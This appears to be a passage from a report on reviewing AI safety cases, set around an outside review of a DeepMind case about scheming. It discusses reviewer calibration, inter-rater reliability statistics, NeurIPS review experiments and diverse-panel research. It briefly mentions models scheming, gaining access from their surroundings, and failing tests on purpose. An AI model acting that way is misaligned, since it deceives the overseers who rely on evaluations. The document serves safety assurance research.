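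The logic check listed 20 defeaters, and the reviewers mark 10 of them as already raised by DeepMind. Those 10 mostly concern what AI systems can do, how closely people will watch them and how far to trust the tests. Five of the 10 new ones concern information, access or abilities that a model could gain from its surroundings. The difference may arise because a team with safety engineers looks beyond the model or, more simply, because outsiders notice what insiders take for granted. One review is not enough evidence to separate these explanations.

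The reviewers' pooled notes from their independent first reading already contained most of the main concerns. The reviewers say that how readily someone spotted these concerns was "clearly correlated" with experience of AI, AI evaluations and safety assurance. This gives some support to choosing reviewers by experience, but it is the team's impression of its own six members, with no figures and no comparison group. The more experienced members presumably also had a say in which concerns the team later judged important, which may partly explain why they seemed to spot more of them.

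When the team reread its first notes at the end, it found a few significant points that nobody had developed. One was that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model might have it partially. A panel should therefore keep its members' first notes, because dividing the work can sharpen some objections but also cause good ones to be lost.

Four person-months is little work for a company that trains frontier models, but three months is a long wait. DeepMind expected its argument to hold for Gemini's immediate successors for four months, so a review that started on the day of publication would have taken most of that time. Some of the delay was avoidable, because the reviewers had to write their own description of the system and their own assessment of how dangerous its failure could be. DeepMind had published neither. They write that with closer contact with DeepMind,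 they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had meant it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision and praised it as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for frontier models. A panel that held it to the standard of a research paper would presumably have judged it more favourably.

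### The dispute over standards

Several of the reviewers' complaints are about missing items that a safety engineer would expect with any safety case, such as a hazard log (a running record of what could go wrong, why, and with what consequences) and a numerical target for the remaining risk. Leaving these out is a fault only if these methods suit a general-purpose AI model, and reviewers from different fields may disagree about that.

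Feakins and colleagues make the safety engineers' best argument by comparing AI systems to aircraft engines. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the danger, and testing is only one of many steps. In their view, AI safety cases mostly argue that a model is safe because the developer found nothing wrong with it shortly before release. They want developers to record, for example, what they did about dangerous material in the training data, what later training added, what risk remained and who accepted it.

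Systems that could cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. The DeepMind reviewers write that no known method can establish a probability that low by testing a conventional system from the outside. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one in a billion trials, testers would need about three billion trials in a row without a failure, and those trials would have to resemble real use.

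AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues also argue that researchers can't rely on this record if they abandon the methods those industries use. This is a good objection to relying on the record, but it doesn't show that the methods would work on AI.

Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, make the best argument on the other side. They say frontier AI is opaque and general-purpose, which makes many known risk assessment techniques hard to apply. An engineer can analyse how each valve in a pump might fail and what would follow, but nobody can yet do this for the parts of a large neural network. It is also impossible to assess every risk scenario individually when millions of people may use a model for whatever they like.

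Feakins and colleagues accept part of this. They think many quantitative methods will be difficult to apply to frontier AI, and that formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets a specification, probably will be too. They also see a difficulty with extreme harms, because engineers usually calculate risk by combining a harm's probability with its severity. If the severity of a catastrophe is effectively infinite, even a negligible chance of it produces an infinite risk.

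One proposal is to apply a principle from British safety law, under which a developer must reduce risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This sets no limit if a catastrophe is treated as infinitely harmful, because no cost is disproportionate to avoiding an infinite harm. Somebody still has to put a finite value on the catastrophe, and an engineering qualification doesn't make someone the right person to do it.

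Some of the disputed methods carry over much better than others. The DeepMind reviewers drew a diagram of the system with 11 components. The language model was one, and the others included the people who set the system's tasks, its memory, its tools and the software that monitors it. The reviewers worked from the available information and did not need to know how the language model works inside, so its opacity is a weak excuse for leaving out such a diagram. Tracking which version the testers examined is ordinary good practice for any software.

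A hazard log is harder to defend as complete when the system has open-ended uses. But arguing from test results has the same problem, because someone had to choose which dangers to test for. The log at least shows a reviewer which dangers the developer considered.

The one-in-a-billion target transfers least well to AI. A reviewer who insisted on it would have to reject every frontier model whose safety case rests on behavioural tests. She might be right if the possible harm were bad enough, but her verdict would follow from the standard alone, without any assessment of the particular safety case. A machine-learning researcher on the same panel might accept the same tests as the best available. Buhl and colleagues expect disagreement about what existing techniques can assure to grow with future systems, and want the field to work towards a shared standard. Until it has one, before reading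 a safety case, a panel that mixes the two fields should agree on what it will require.

The fields also disagree about how much the organisation matters. Feakins and colleagues criticise Hilton and colleagues' list of open problems for AI safety cases for implying that arguments based on an organisation's culture are relevant only to less capable systems. They argue that a more capable and opaque system depends more on the people running it. Their argument is the stronger one, because when reviewers cannot inspect what a model will do, the staff who can notice trouble and switch it off matter more, even if a good safety culture cannot make up for a dangerous model.

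### Knowing a field and judging probabilities

A specialist who finds a fault that everyone else missed may still be poor at estimating how likely a system is to be safe. Knowing a field helps her tell strong claims from weak ones, but estimating probabilities well also requires calibration. If she is well calibrated, about 90% of the claims she calls 90% likely turn out to be true.

Suppose the break-in investigator assesses 100 claims from old safety cases. She gives 70 of them a 99% chance of being true and the other 30 a 50% chance. Later checks show that 63 of the 70 and 9 of the 30 were true. A second reviewer knows nothing about security but knows that 72% of such claims are true, so he gives every claim a 72% chance.

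The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. A lower score is better. The investigator scores about 0.14 and the other reviewer 0.20, although only the other reviewer is perfectly calibrated. He cannot identify any claim that deserves more doubt than the rest, so he does not help find faults.

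Her overconfidence matters more when the panel judges the whole argument. If she gives each of the four sub-claims in the cyber example 99% and treats her doubts as statistically independent, she will be 96% confident in the whole argument. But claims she calls 99% likely are true only 90% of the time, so her confidence should be about 66%.

The little available evidence on whether experts predict better than other people comes from outside safety cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. On the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate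 overall.

This result counts against assuming that the person who knows most about a subject will give the best probabilities, and equally against replacing experts with forecasters, who did no better. The tie doesn't show that either group was well calibrated, since both could have been badly calibrated in different ways, and it could hide a gap on a single subject such as AI. The participants were also predicting events over a few years, not looking for the missing threat in a 100-page argument, a task where an expert's knowledge ought to help most.

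Two of the DeepMind reviewers tried to weigh the test evidence by estimating how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. The exercise helped them look at the evidence from several angles, but the estimates were not directly useful. The team reported its judgements in words such as "moderate" and "weak", because numbers would have been highly subjective and the test results overlapped. However, judgements expressed in words can be just as overconfident without readers noticing, and they are harder to check afterwards.

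A panel could check its members' calibration on questions that resolve quickly. In the cyber example, before an outside team tests the model, each reviewer could state the probability that the team's score will be at least double the developer's. After a few dozen such questions, the panel would know which reviewers' confident estimates to discount. Good results would not prove that a reviewer can judge the chance of a catastrophe, but bad results would be a reason to give her probability estimates less weight than her objections.

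## How far reviewers agree, and how many are needed

One reviewer's score is a poor guide to another's score for the same document. In studies of scientific journals, research grants and intelligence reports, differences between the documents usually account for only about 20% to 40% of the variation in individual reviewers' scores. Averaging several reviewers' scores helps, by an amount that can be calculated with a simple formula, but only if the reviewers don't all make the same mistakes.

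### Two measures of agreement

Suppose two reviewers score the same five safety cases out of 10, and each accepts any case they score at 5 or more.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Average | A's verdict | B's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Reject | Reject |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Accept | Reject |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | Reject | Accept |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | Accept | Accept |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | Accept | Accept |

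Researchers measure reviewers' agreement on numerical scores with the intraclass correlation (ICC). They measure agreement on categories such as accept and reject with a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, most often Cohen's kappa.

The two reviewers' scores differ by two points on every case, so a single score has an error variance of 2. The five averages have a variance of 2.5, which includes some error. Averaging two scores halves the error variance to 1, leaving 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 for real differences between the cases. The total variance of a single score is therefore 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, and the ICC is 1.5 / 3.5, or 0.43.

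Without cases 1 and 5, the reviewers are still two points apart on each remaining case, but the three case averages have a variance of only 1, which is what error alone would produce. The ICC therefore falls to zero, although neither reviewer has changed a score. A low ICC can mean that the reviewers disagree a lot or that the cases are much alike. Gwet (2021), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, warns that the usual ICC may not apply when the things rated are too similar.

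Kappa starts from the verdicts. The reviewers agree on three cases out of five, or 60%. Each accepts 60% of the cases, so if they chose at random they would both accept 36% and both reject 16%, and would agree on 52%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

kappa = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17

Kappa does not measure how far apart the scores were. It treats case 3, with scores of 4 and 6, as complete disagreement, and would treat scores of 5 and 10 as complete agreement. It is still more informative than a plain percentage when one verdict is rare. If two reviewers judge 100 safety cases and each rejects five, but never the same five, they agree on 90% of the cases. Their kappa is −0.05, because reviewers rejecting cases at random at the same rate would agree slightly more often.

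### Averaging several reviewers

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average. Treat each score as the document's real quality plus the reviewer's error, and set the total variance of a single score at 1. If r is the ICC for one reviewer, real differences contribute r and error contributes 1 − r. When k reviewers score the same document, the real part of their average stays at r, because they are all looking at the same thing. Their errors partly cancel, so the error part shrinks to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average is the real part divided by the total, r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which rearranges to:

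reliability of the mean of k reviewers = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If the reliability of a single reviewer (r) is 0.3, a panel of three has a reliability of 0.56, a panel of five 0.68 and a panel of ten 0.81. Going from one reviewer to three adds 0.26, while going from five to ten adds only 0.13.

The formula assumes that the reviewers' errors are statistically independent. Averaging doesn't remove an error the reviewers share, and the ICC counts it as agreement, so the formula would still give 0.81 for ten reviewers with the same blind spot.

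### Scoring the reasoning in intelligence reports

Intelligence analysis is the closest comparison to reviewing a safety case, since a reviewer there also judges whether evidence and reasoning support a conclusion. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken judgements about Iraq's weapons, the US Congress made intelligence agencies adopt standards for good reasoning, and an office now checks reports against them. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether different people would apply these standards in the same way.

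After two hours of training, 15 people separately scored the same 64 reports on eight criteria, such as whether the report explained its uncertainties and considered alternatives. The reports answered four invented intelligence problems that needed no outside knowledge. All 15 scorers held or were studying for research degrees in the humanities and had experience of marking essays.

| Raters averaged | ICC | 95% confidence interval |
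|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.42 to 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.94 |

Marcoci and colleagues advise using at least three raters. On the scale they use, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.60 or more is good, and three is the smallest group whose average ICC (0.61) reaches 0.60. They say "at least" because they expect real intelligence problems to be harder than the ones in their study. The 0.60 threshold is a convention. Other researchers reserve "good" for an ICC of at least 0.75, which would have taken about six of these raters. The interval for three raters is also wide, so some trios did much worse than the average.

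Removing one criterion from the scoring sheet improved reliability about as much as doubling the panel. When the researchers dropped the criterion on charts and other visual information, the ICC for three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.77 for six raters using the full sheet. The researchers chose which criterion to drop after seeing the results, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere, but revising a form costs much less than doubling a panel.

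The raters also complained that the sheet rewarded box-ticking. One said a report could score highly for a clear message without addressing the question. A panel that scored safety cases on a similar sheet might agree closely about whether each section was present but miss that the threat analysis was wrong.

These raters were not intelligence analysts, and they had at most about half an hour per report, since they had to assess 64 in four working days. Marcoci and colleagues do not know whether senior assessors would agree more, because of their experience, or less, because real reports are harder to assess.

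### Journals and grants

Scientific review has been studied much more, and single reviewers do no better there. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC was 0.34, or 0.23 under a method that gives large studies more weight. The average kappa was 0.17, the same as in the five-case example above. Larger studies reported less agreement, which suggests that journals were more likely to publish small studies when agreement was high. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that reports of high agreement are less credible than reports of low agreement.

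In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They compared 43 reviewers' ratings and written critiques of 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. The outcome of a review depended more on who reviewed the application than on the research it proposed.

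The applications were similar in quality, so the finding is less damning than it sounds. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had funded all of them, some at once and the rest after revision. Using such a narrow range causes the same problem as dropping cases 1 and 5 from the table. The study shows that reviewers couldn't separate very good proposals from good ones, but it doesn't show whether they could recognise a bad one. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes a similar problem in seven earlier studies, which found ICCs between 0.00 and 0.50 for groups of reviewers. Several of them used a narrow range, such as the top 18% of applications, and a later analysis of the full range found higher figures.

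The reason for the disagreement may matter more for safety cases than its size. In Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, one of the investigators explains that each reviewer was consistent, but they differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score. Members of a safety case panel could likewise agree on the faults and still give different verdicts. They could reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which kinds of fault would be enough to reject a case.

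*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study and analyses 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. The table compares it with the other studies that report an ICC for one reviewer, including *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012), on the Austrian Science Fund. In the last column, Hesselberg and colleagues calculated the figures for their own study, and the rest come from applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the published ICCs.

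| Study | What reviewers scored | ICC for one reviewer | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoci and colleagues | Intelligence reports | 0.37 | 6 |
| Bornmann and colleagues | Journal manuscripts | 0.23 to 0.34 | 6 to 10 |
| Mutz and colleagues | Austrian grants | 0.26 | 9 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Norwegian grants | 0.18 to 0.29 | 8 to 14 |

The Foundation Dam had the lowest ICC of the Norwegian funders, yet its reviewers were the closest together. On a scale from 1 to 7, their scores were on average only 0.54 points from the application's mean. Dam's applications received very similar scores, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between applications. This may also explain the apparent exception in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015), which found very high agreement among experts assessing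 European Union research grants. The paper measured agreement in points, and most of the proposals scored well.

Specialists' scores were about 15% further apart than those of general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected specialists to agree more. Specialists may notice more to argue about, or the funders may send them the most difficult applications. Correcting every score for its reviewer's usual severity would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications, so replacing a few unusually harsh or lenient reviewers would not remove it.

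A fixed group of reviewers may be more reliable. Bornmann and colleagues describe a trial in which a few expert readers each assessed every proposal in their subfield. Reliability reached 0.88 with an average of 4.3 readers. This is some reason to prefer a standing panel, which sees many safety cases, to one assembled for each case. However, the 0.88 is for ratings of the applicants, and reviewers may agree more easily about people with a track record than about an argument.

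A panel also needs more reviewers when its scores must support finer distinctions. An NIH working group recommended at least four reviewers per grant application. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008) calculated in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* that the agency would need substantially more to achieve the precision it required of its scores.

### Two committees, the same papers

Studies of individual scores leave out the later stages of a real decision, such as discussion and the chair's ruling. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice tested the whole process by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs in 2014 and analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and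 colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 experiment, in which neither committee knew that another was judging the same papers.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Kappa, calculated from these counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

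About half of the accepted papers would therefore have changed if the conference had rerun its review. The 2021 figures slightly overstate how often the committees agreed, because Beygelzimer and colleagues count withdrawn papers as agreement. The 580 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers.

Many of the disputed papers were close calls. Disagreement in 2021 falls from 23% to 16% if two verdicts count as consistent whenever a committee's chair had marked the decision as one that could shift. But even when a panel is unanimous, another panel may disagree. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two committees reached opposite verdicts.

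Some disagreements arose because only one committee found a fault, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method. Averaging scores is the wrong remedy for these, because if two of three reviewers miss a broken proof, their scores outweigh the objection of the one who found it. Reviewers were especially inconsistent about ethical concerns, which lie outside most machine-learning researchers' training. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other 22, but only three were on both lists. A panel of machine-learning engineers might be just as inconsistent about which parts of a safety case to refer to an outside specialist.

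The 2014 data also suggest that the Spearman-Brown formula can be too optimistic. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, half the variation in scores reflected opinions particular to one reviewer. That makes r about 0.5. With three reviewers on each committee, the formula then predicts a correlation of 0.75 between the two committees' average scores. The actual correlation was 0.55 (standard error 0.065). Reviewers seem to have agreed more with members of their own committee than with members of the other, and they may have influenced each other. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) found that discussion can increase agreement within a panel of grant reviewers without bringing its scores closer to those of other panels.

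The most recent work uses existing reviews. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, describes the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements of their kind, and estimates the same quantity for ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Using 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025, Huang statistically separated paper quality from reviewer noise, then simulated two committees for each paper that got a decision. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the years. This is probably a little low, because the method gave 21.9% when Huang checked it against the 26.6% from NeurIPS 2021. The study is also a preprint by one independent researcher. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that, given two conference papers, a second reviewer prefers the same one as the first 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

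### From papers and grants to one safety case

The studies of safety cases described in earlier sections do not measure how far people agree on a verdict about an AI system. The six outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case published a joint assessment, which does not show how close their separate verdicts would have been. Any figure for a human panel therefore has to come from other fields.

Reviewers may agree more on a safety case than on a conference paper. Reviewers of papers judge novelty and importance, which are partly matters of taste, while a safety case raises more questions of fact. Conferences also have limited places, so their reviewers are in effect ranking papers against each other. A safety case review can also take months, though the extra time may not help much, since the Norwegian funders' in-depth reviews were only about 6% closer together than the others. But reviewers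 of AI safety cases lack a shared standard, which could easily outweigh these advantages.

Carrying over the ICCs themselves would be a mistake, because an ICC describes a set of documents and a panel reviews only one. Whether two panels would agree on that document depends on how close it is to the line between acceptance and rejection. Suppose a panel accepts a safety case if its average score is at least 6 out of 10. Suppose also that individual scores follow a bell curve around the average that all comparable reviewers would give, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and statistically independent errors. The table shows how often two such panels would reach opposite verdicts.

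| Reviewers on each panel | Case that reviewers would score 8 on average | Case that reviewers would score 6.5 on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 47% |
| 3 | 2% | 40% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 25% |

Three reviewers are enough unless the safety case is borderline, in which case even ten are too few. If a panel's average rating is close to the acceptance threshold, the panel would do better to report that the case is borderline and ask the developer for more evidence than to add reviewers.

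*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones. If this is because weaknesses are easier to agree on than merits, it is good news for safety case review, since a second panel would usually confirm a rejection.

When one verdict is rarer than the other, a second panel is less likely to repeat it, whatever the reviewers' skill. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers and each accepted under a quarter of them. The other committee reversed 51% of acceptances but only 15% of rejections. For safety cases, the rarer verdict may well be rejection, because developers are unlikely to submit a case they expect to fail. Suppose panels reject 10% of cases and have the NeurIPS kappa of 0.34. Two panels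 would agree on 88% of cases, but when one rejected a case, the other would accept it nearly 60% of the time. A developer whose case was rejected would therefore have a better than even chance of approval if it could choose a second panel.

A regulator could measure how often its own panels disagree by copying the NeurIPS design, but having two panels judge only a tenth of its cases would not be enough. To measure a disagreement rate of about 25% to within 10 percentage points, it would need around 72 cases judged twice. A regulator that received 20 safety cases a year would have to send every case to two panels for nearly four years.

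## Whether a multidisciplinary panel assesses better

A panel from several fields should find more faults than a panel of the same size from one field, unless nearly all the faults belong to that field. Experiments only partly support this, and they mostly tested people from one profession. Whether a mixed panel also reaches a better verdict depends on whether its members make different mistakes and on how much accuracy the panel loses when it replaces a well-qualified reviewer with someone from another field.

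### Twenty faults and four reviewers

Suppose a safety case contains 20 faults. Ten concern machine-learning measurement, such as a test that the model could fail on purpose, and ten concern safety engineering, such as a monthly update that nobody retests. Each reviewer specializes in one of these fields and has a 50% chance of noticing any given fault in it, but only a 10% chance for any given fault in the other. All these chances are independent.

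A panel of four machine-learning engineers misses a measurement fault only if all four overlook it, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so it finds 9.4 of the ten measurement faults on average. It misses a safety engineering fault 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and finds 3.4 of those ten, for a total of 12.8. A panel with two people from each field misses any given fault 20% of the time (0.5² × 0.9²) and finds about 16 of the 20.

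The mixed panel's total stays at 16 however the faults divide between the fields. The other panels' totals do not.

| Panel | 10 measurement faults, 10 safety engineering | 18 measurement, 2 safety engineering | 2 measurement, 18 safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four machine-learning engineers | 12.8 | 17.6 | 8.1 |
| Three machine-learning engineers, one safety engineer | 15.2 | 17.2 | 13.2 |
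| Two of each | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

The four machine-learning engineers beat the evenly mixed panel only if at least 16 of the 20 faults lie in their field. Whoever picks the panel doesn't know beforehand how the faults divide, since the review is meant to find them. Replacing one of the four engineers with a safety engineer is a sensible precaution, because the panel then finds on average 0.3 fewer faults if 18 concern measurement, but 2.4 more if the faults divide evenly.

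The mixed panel's advantage depends heavily on how little each reviewer notices outside her own field. If the 10% chance were 30%, the single-field panel would find 17 of the evenly divided faults and the mixed panel 17.5, a difference hardly worth recruiting from two professions. A reviewer trained in both fields is even more useful. Two such reviewers, each with a 50% chance of noticing any given fault, would find 15, almost as many as the mixed panel of four finds when the chance outside each reviewer's field is 10%.

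Shared blind spots, however, favor a mixed panel. Suppose every machine-learning engineer notices the same half of the measurement faults and misses the rest, and every safety engineer likewise notices the same half of the faults in their own field. A second specialist from either field then finds nothing new in that field. Even when 18 of the 20 faults concern measurement, four machine-learning engineers now find 9.7 faults, while the evenly mixed panel finds 11.9.

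These totals count every fault equally, but one missing threat can matter more than a dozen badly worded claims. It might therefore be sensible to include the one specialist who would notice that threat, even if the panel then finds fewer faults overall.

### Software inspectors with assigned roles

Software engineers have tested a cheaper way to get varied perspectives on a document, by having people from one profession read it in different roles. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996), Basili, Green and colleagues recruited volunteers from the professional developers at a NASA software laboratory to search requirements documents, which set out what a program has to do, for defects the researchers had planted. A 17-page description of a cash machine contained 29 defects, a 16-page description of a parking garage had 27, and two 27-page NASA documents had 15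 each.

Each developer first looked for defects using their usual method. The researchers then taught each developer one of three roles and handed out different documents. Testers had to write a test for every requirement, designers had to sketch a design, and users had to write a user's manual. The researchers simulated teams by pooling the lists of one tester, one designer and one user, who did not meet, and counting the different defects. These simulated teams found significantly more of the defects than teams using the usual method.

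The experiment does not show that variety caused the gain. Everyone used the usual method first, so practice may account for some of it. (The researchers chose this order because readers can't easily forget a method they have just learned.) The roles also gave each reader something concrete to do, which may help even when every reader has the same task. Basili and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which readers with a defined search task did about 35% better than readers with a checklist or no set method, and the checklist readers did no better than those with no method.

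Isolating the effect of variety requires comparing three readers in different roles with three readers in the same role. A later experiment with 30 graduate students, ten in each role, came close to this. Readers in the three roles did not differ significantly in how many defects they found or in which parts of the defect list they covered, so three testers might have done as well as a tester, a designer and a user.

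Other replications of the original result have been mixed. In one, individual readers found about 70% of the defects whether they used roles or checklists, but simulated teams of three checklist readers found more than simulated teams of three role readers. Since the individuals did equally well, the defects found by role readers must have overlapped more, although assigning roles is meant to reduce overlap. In another, 18 practitioners inspected design diagrams. Teams with roles found 58% of the defects on average and did better than teams with checklists.

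We would expect this uneven record if a role changes where a reader looks but not what she knows. A developer who plays the tester still has a developer's knowledge, so she may be about as likely as her colleagues to spot the defects a tester would catch. Her case resembles the version of the 20-fault example that uses 30% instead of 10%. A machine-learning engineer who plays the attacker still lacks an investigator's knowledge of past break-ins. The failed replications are therefore good evidence against assigning roles as a substitute for recruiting specialists, but much weaker evidence against recruiting them.

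The simulated-team method is worth copying for safety cases. Suppose eight machine-learning engineers and eight safety engineers each work alone to list the faults planted in the same safety case. By combining their lists, a researcher could compare the 70 possible panels of four machine-learning engineers with the 784 possible panels of two engineers from each field, without convening any of them. The result would still rest on only 16 people. Someone with no stake in the outcome would also have to choose the faults, because the number from each field could determine which type of panel finds more.

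### Usability evaluators

Reviewers differ a great deal even within one profession, so some of a mixed panel's benefit comes simply from having several people. Usability researchers, who look for the difficulties people have with websites and other products, call this variation the evaluator effect. They usually measure agreement between two evaluators by dividing the number of problems both found by the number at least one found. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* reports a median agreement of 27% across 33 published and unpublished results, with a range of 4% to 75%. The 4% came from four teams that evaluated a desktop calendar and listed 162 problems, only one of which appeared on all four lists.

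Many of those evaluators chose their own methods and watched different users. *Is What You See What You Get?*, by Sauro, Atkins and colleagues, reports that agreement is higher when everyone watches the same users, but still averages only 48% across 11 results. In their own study, four researchers separately watched 16 videos of people looking for a flight on an airline's website. They found 38 different problems, 18 of which were noticed by only one researcher.

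The published counts also show what each evaluator would have added to a panel of two. The table pairs each of the others with Evaluator E, who was the most experienced and found the most problems.

| Evaluator | Problems found alone | Different problems found together with E |
|---|---|---|
| E | 26 | – |
| D | 21 | 33 |
| C | 17 | 30 |
| Y | 14 | 32 |

Y found the fewest problems but adds six to E's list, while C adds only four. Choosing between C and Y by individual score would therefore give E a shorter combined list. Ability still matters, since D, the second-best evaluator, adds the most. C and D together found 26 problems, as many as E found alone.

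This is one small study, and the 38 problems include only those that at least one of the four evaluators noticed. But it suggests that a panel should judge a candidate by what she would add to its existing members, which a ranking of candidates can't show. Capture-recapture would have misled the researchers here, because the lists of C and Y, which overlapped most, give an estimate of about 24 problems in total, well below the 38 that the four found.

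More reviewers also produce more entries that aren't faults. Sauro and colleagues had 61 entries after merging duplicates, and discarded 23 as design suggestions or harmless observations. Some of these arose because the evaluators weren't told what counted as a problem. A panel from several fields would probably need such instructions even more, because each member is less able to tell what is normal in the others' fields.

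### The argument that diversity beats ability

The evaluator counts may support the stronger claim that a varied group can outperform a group of the most able individuals. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) makes the best-known argument for this claim, using a computer simulation and a theorem.

In the simulation, a problem is a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and the aim is to reach a high value. Each problem solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12. It checks the point one step ahead, moves there if the value is higher, and stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when no solver can improve on the current point.

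Hong and Page found that groups of ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average value of 94.53, compared with 92.56 for groups of the ten best individual solvers, a result they summarise as "diversity trumps ability". The best solvers tended to use the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

The solvers in this simulation varied very little in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing solvers at random lost almost no ability. Someone who has investigated break-ins surely has a much larger advantage over someone who hasn't in judging whether a threat list is complete.

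The theorem has four main conditions. No solver ever makes a solution worse, no solver always finds the best solution, every solution short of the best has at least one solver who can move on from it, and one solver is better on average than all the others. Under these conditions, there is a large group size and an even larger pool size for which a random group beats an equally large group of top performers selected from the pool.

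In outline, the proof is that a large enough random group will almost certainly include every kind of solver, so someone can always improve on the current solution until the group reaches the best one. In a large enough pool, the top performers are all copies of the single best solver, so they all get stuck where that solver does, no matter how many of them there are.

The mathematician Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because two solutions might be equally good, so a solver could move between them without improving anything. Ruling out ties fixes this. To show that the corrected theorem is trivial, Thompson imagines six solvers and an unlimited supply of copies of each. Fifty picked at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, while the best 50 out of 10,000 will all be copies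 of one solver. The group with all six kinds unsurprisingly does better, but employers don't choose between groups like these.

Thompson also reran the simulation with groups built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the median random group, so she attributed the original result to randomness.

Two papers reject parts of her argument. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but values her discussion of randomness. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends diversity as the explanation and attributes the confusion to unclear ways of measuring diversity.

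Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) give the most useful reply in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They repeated the simulation with groups of nine, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. Groups built to cover as many step lengths as possible then beat the random groups. Hong and Page's measure doesn't capture this coverage because it compares step lengths position by position. It treats a solver with steps 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one with steps 9, 5 and 6, although both have the same three steps.

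Grim and colleagues also found the main limit of the result. The values on the circle are random, so the "best" solvers on one problem are just lucky and have no advantage on the next. When the researchers gave neighbouring points similar values, the same solvers did well across problems, as experts should. Groups of top performers then beat random groups, though only slightly (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting, on a scale up to 1). Random groups did better again when solvers could use a wider range of step lengths.

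*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) explains why random groups did so well in the original simulation. In nearly half the cases, the ten random solvers had all 12 step lengths between them, so they could try every possible step. When Reijula and Kuorikoski changed the problem so that skill could help, top performers did better in small groups on simpler tasks, while random solvers did slightly better in larger groups on more complex tasks. They still expect diversity to help groups in general, but conclude that these models can't show when it beats ability.

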